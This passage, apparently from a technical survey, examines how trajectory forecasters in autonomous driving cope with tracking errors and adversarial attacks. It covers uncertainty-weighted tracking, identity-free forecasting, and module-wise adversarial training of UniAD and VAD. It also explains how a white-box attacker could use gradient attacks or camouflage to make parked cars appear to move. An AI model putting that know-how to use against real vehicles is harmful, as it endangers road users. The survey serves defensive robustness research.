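| Several matches, with their quality | 111.0 |

The paper gives no unit, but centimetres would be plausible. Training on realistic histories reduced the error by 20%, while keeping several matches and their quality reduced it by only another 3.5%.

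Sharing histories also gives a duplicate box beside a real car that car's history and a similar forecast, which Zhang and colleagues consider helpful for planning. However, it might also give a parked van some of the movement of a car passing close to it. The scores should limit this, but the experiments do not include an attacker who tries to raise them.

### A position with its own error estimate

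Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, keep the tracker and calculate an uncertainty for every position it outputs. Each box that could belong to a track has a matching cost, a size and a confidence score. The method turns the costs into weights that add up to 1, then combines the boxes. In each direction:

```
variance of box k   = (box size)² / confidence
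position passed on  = Σ weight(k) × position(k)
variance passed on  = Σ weight(k) × variance(k)                       location
                    + Σ weight(k) × (position(k) − position passed on)²   matching
```

A low-confidence box increases the first part of the variance, and several plausible boxes that are far apart increase the second. For each frame, the predictor receives two coordinates, two standard deviations and a correlation, and its forecasts take the same form.

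The training also imitates tracking errors by adding noise to the histories. Part of the error in one frame carries over to the next, and the typical size of the noise comes from a real tracker's errors. A copy of the predictor, called the teacher, receives the clean histories. The predictor is given only the noisy histories and learns to match the teacher's average forecast. The teacher is not needed after training.

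The main tests used pedestrians in surveillance videos, Oxford Town Centre and VIRAT, with the first 80% of each video for training and the rest for testing. On Oxford Town Centre, the average displacement error (ADE) of the best of 20 forecasts was:

| Training | VISTA | MART | SingularTrajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean histories | 1.57 m | 0.81 m | 0.91 m |
| Clean histories, Kalman filter added in use | 0.69 m | 0.76 m | 0.76 m |
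| The tracker's own output | 0.91 m | 0.68 m | 0.72 m |
| Clean histories with drifting noise | 0.64 m | 0.58 m | 0.60 m |
| Drifting noise and a teacher | 0.56 m | 0.51 m | 0.54 m |

These gains are large, but all five versions receive the uncertainty, so the table shows the benefit of the training. In a separate test on VISTA that isolated the effect of the uncertainty, the error was 0.72 metres without it, 0.67 when the predictor received it, and 0.64 when the forecast also included it. Together, the two changes reduced the error by 11%, much less than the training did. The 2022 method showed the same pattern.

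The forecasts' uncertainty estimates also became more accurate. When VISTA was trained on clean histories, the area meant to contain the true position 95% of the time contained it only 26% of the time. The full method raised this to 86%, but the area grew from 0.8 to 8 square metres.

### Forecasting without identities

*RealTraj* (Fujii, Saito and Hachiuma, 2024) addresses missed detections, position errors and identity switches together. Its predictor receives the positions of all pedestrians in each frame, without labels that link a person across frames. To select whose trajectory to forecast, the software shifts the coordinates so that this person's latest position is the origin.

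The network first trains on simulated crowds in which the researchers delete some positions and add random noise to others. It learns to forecast, and at the same time to fill in the missing positions, remove the noise and work out which positions belong to the same person. It then trains on real detections. On JRDB, a dataset recorded by a mobile robot, the ADE was:

| Training before the real data | Complete input | Missed detections | Position errors |
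|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 m | 0.91 m | 0.84 m |
| Forecasting only | 0.42 m | 0.53 m | 0.70 m |
| Forecasting and the three extra tasks | 0.36 m | 0.42 m | 0.43 m |

The researchers also swapped the identities of people within 5 metres of each other. This greatly increased the errors of two other predictors but did not affect theirs, because it receives no identities. Their predictor still has to infer who is who, so two people walking close together could confuse it, but the swap test does not measure this kind of error.

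This design looks promising for the parked van and the passing car. The predictor would receive a position at the kerb in every frame and a separate series of positions moving along the road, with no false link between them. Like the track-free network that Trabelsi and colleagues tested, it offers less protection against cardboard or camouflage, which move the positions themselves. The simulated position errors are random, whereas an attacker wants errors that all point the same way. The method also makes no forecast for anyone the detector misses in the latest frame.

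### When the false box looks certain

None of the experiments described here tested these predictors against a deliberate attack. Their uncertainty estimates come from accidental errors, for instance when an object is partly hidden and the detector becomes less confident, but an attack does not necessarily lower the detector's confidence.

The earlier filter example can show the difference. There, the position gain of 0.5 determined how far a new box moved the parked car's estimated position. Suppose the gain now depends on the detector's confidence:

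```
position gain = 1 / (1 + 0.9 / confidence)
```

At a confidence of 0.9 the gain is still 0.5. At lower confidence it falls, and the speed gain falls in proportion. The forecast errors three seconds ahead are then:

| Confidence in the false boxes | Position gain | One box 1 m off | Drift of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.7 m | 2.6 m |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.9 m | 1.7 m |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 m | 0.8 m |

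The parked car's forecast conflicts with the victim vehicle's path once the error exceeds 1.2 metres. If the attack lowers the confidence to 0.3, the single false box no longer causes a conflict, but the drift still does. If the confidence stays at 0.9, the weighting does not change either outcome.

The weighting can also make the filter underestimate real movement. A car that really pulls out while partly hidden may have a confidence of 0.3 as well. With boxes at 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 metres, the filter would forecast 1.7 metres for a car that will have moved 3.6 metres.

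The defence by Da Silva Martins and colleagues would probably fail against the camouflage attack. It calculates the location part of the variance from the box's size and the detector's confidence. Ju and colleagues explicitly penalise changes in both when they design the attack, and a box that keeps both would look as reliable as a true one. Da Silva Martins and colleagues describe their formula as a rough cue that other estimates could replace.

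The matching part of the variance does not depend on confidence in the same way, but it is small during an identity swap because the attack works only when the two people are close together. In the earlier example of the attacker who runs up behind a pedestrian, the tracker expects the pedestrian at −0.2 metres and finds boxes at 0 and −0.4 metres. Both are equally close, so if distance were the only cost, each would get half the weight and the standard deviation would be just 0.2 metres. Da Silva Martins and colleagues also exclude recovery from a completed identity switch from their method.

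The variance would be larger for the van and the passing car, which are 2 metres apart. But if the two boxes had equal weight, the method would place the van 1 metre out in the road, where there is no vehicle. A single position with an error estimate cannot represent that the van is in one of two places.

An attacker might even exploit the uncertainty directly. If a planner avoided the whole area of uncertainty around the parked car's forecast position, the attacker would only have to increase the detector's uncertainty to make the planner react, even if the forecast position never moved. For example, a circular area of 8 square metres has a radius of 1.6 metres, more than the 1.2 metres that separate the parked car from a conflict. The 8 square metre figure comes from pedestrians, so this is only an illustration.

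A more useful estimate would come from something harder for the attacker to control, and the detector with random dropout is one candidate. In the earlier invented case, five runs on the same scan shifted the box by between 0.1 and 0.9 metres. Passing that spread to the predictor, instead of only the average, would indicate that the box's position was uncertain even if every run was confident. An adaptive attacker would have to find cardboard positions that shift the box equally in every run.

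### Passing features instead of boxes

UniAD and VAD instead each use one network to process camera images, forecast the movement of other road users and plan the car's own path. UniAD has modules for tracking, mapping, forecasting motion, predicting which areas will be occupied, and planning. Its modules exchange queries, which are lists of learned numbers like those in the newer trackers. VAD represents the scene as vectors and has less clearly separated modules.

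In principle, a query can contain evidence that is missing from the box. If a parked car's wheels are still and its outline stays beside the same lamp post, the motion module might learn to treat the car as stationary even when its estimated position drifts, but nothing guarantees this. Ivanovic and colleagues note that joint models include uncertainty only implicitly, which makes its effect hard to examine. An engineer can read a standard deviation of 0.5 metres and test what happens when it doubles, but cannot easily do the same with the several hundred learned numbers in a query.

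Joint training also removes the break in the gradient that forced Lou and colleagues to search in two stages. Developers train a joint model by sending gradients from the plan back to the images, and an attacker with a copy of the model can use the same route:

```
effect of a pixel on the plan =
    effect of the pixel on the tracking features
  × effect of the tracking features on the motion features
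  × effect of the motion features on the plan
```

An attacker can therefore use one run of projected gradient descent (PGD) to alter the pixels so that a parked car's predicted trajectory crosses the victim vehicle's path, or to change the victim's plan directly. The attacker still needs white-box access and a way to put the altered pixels in front of the camera.

### Adversarial training for every module

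*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a training method intended to make UniAD and VAD more robust. The method adds worst-case noise to the images and to the features that pass between modules, whereas ordinary adversarial training would alter only the images. It chooses all the noise to increase the modules' combined loss. During training, it gives more weight to modules whose loss is falling slowly.

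They started from finished models and trained UniAD for three more epochs and VAD for ten. One epoch of UniAD took a day on eight graphics cards. They then attacked the nuScenes camera images and measured the average distance in metres between the planned path and the recorded one over the next three seconds. This is a planning error for the victim vehicle, not a forecast error for other road users:

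| Attack | UniAD, before → after | VAD, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 → 1.28 m | 0.73 → 1.08 m |
| One gradient step | 2.18 → 1.62 m | 0.96 → 0.94 m |
| PGD, five steps | 2.43 → 1.72 m | 0.93 → 0.89 m |
| AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks | 2.55 → 1.78 m | 1.35 → 1.24 m |

The training is a reasonable trade-off for UniAD, since it adds 0.2 metres to the error without an attack and reduces the error under the PGD attack by about 0.7 metres. Plain adversarial training did better against the one-step attack, with errors as low as 1.30 metres, but worse against the stronger attacks.

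Training raises VAD's error without an attack by 0.35 metres, or almost half, to 1.08 metres, and lowers its errors under attack by at most 0.11 metres. This looks like a poor trade-off, but the 1.08 figure is doubtful. It would mean that the trained VAD plans better under a PGD attack (0.89 metres) than without one. Under attacks transferred from the ordinary VAD, the trained version's error was only 0.73 metres. The figure may be a misprint, since 1.08 is also the ordinary UniAD's error without an attack. If so, the effect of training on VAD's error without an attack is unknown. The text also gives a reduction of 0.58 metres for VAD, which the table does not support.

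The attacks on VAD may have been too weak as well. Five steps of PGD damaged the ordinary model slightly less than a single step did, although more steps should make the attack stronger.

In an adaptive test, Zhang and colleagues added noise to the models' internal features while the models were running. The most damaging version targeted the plan. Training reduced UniAD's error under this attack by 3.49 metres, or 58%, which implies a drop from about 6 metres to 2.5, still a large error. This is a worst-case test, because an attacker at the roadside cannot alter features inside the car's computer.

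The link between tracking and motion forecasting was the most fragile. Training UniAD with noise in this link alone helped more than training it with noise in any other single place. When the researchers used all but one kind of noise, omitting the noise in this link hurt most. They repeated each setting 20 times. This link corresponds to the state history in a modular system, so joint training does not seem to have removed the weakness that indirect attacks exploit.

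One published scene closely resembles the parked-car example. Under a PGD attack, UniAD forecasts that most of the vehicles parked along a street will move. It plans a path to avoid the forecast movement and would hit a stationary vehicle on the left. After module-wise training, it forecasts that the vehicles will stay parked and plans a path along the middle of the road. This is direct evidence that a joint model can wrongly forecast that parked cars will move, but it is a single scene, and the attack altered the camera images digitally.

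The researchers also tested both models' driving in the CARLA simulator with a fixed noise pattern over the camera images. VAD's driving score fell from 37.7 to 25.6. The table lists 35.4 for the trained version under attack, which would be a near-complete recovery, but the text gives 26.9, which would be almost none. UniAD's score changed by less than two points throughout.

### Attacks on the whole system

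Most studies of attacks on end-to-end driving measure how the victim vehicle drives. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested UniAD and VAD in traffic with adversarial vehicles, which is closer to a direct attack. Both models performed well in normal traffic but much worse with the adversarial vehicles. In one example, UniAD planned an evasive path but still collided.

*UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2024) calculates a single faint pattern that disturbs steering and speed when laid over every image in a driving video. The average steering error was between 3.5 and 29 degrees, depending on the model. *AD²* also measures the effect on driving. It attacks the cameras of end-to-end models and leaves their other sensors unchanged.

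*Off the Rails* (2026) attacks planners that generate several possible paths and choose one by score. On one recorded drive, a specially designed patch doubled the collision rate of two planners, from 16.7% to 33.3%. Against another planner, a patch with a random texture had a 100% success rate but did not increase collisions. Success rates can therefore be misleading even when researchers measure the plan directly.

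Driving outcomes matter most for safety, but they do not show which part of a joint model failed. A planner could react to a false forecast in one scene and ignore it in another, or it could swerve because the attack disturbed the model's map rather than its perception of other vehicles. UniAD outputs a forecast for every vehicle it tracks, so researchers could measure the average trajectory distance (ATD) and collision rate (CR) for parked cars, as in the modular attacks. Rendering the camouflage onto a vehicle in those scenes would test whether a joint model still identifies the vehicle as stationary or whether its features shift with the bounding box.
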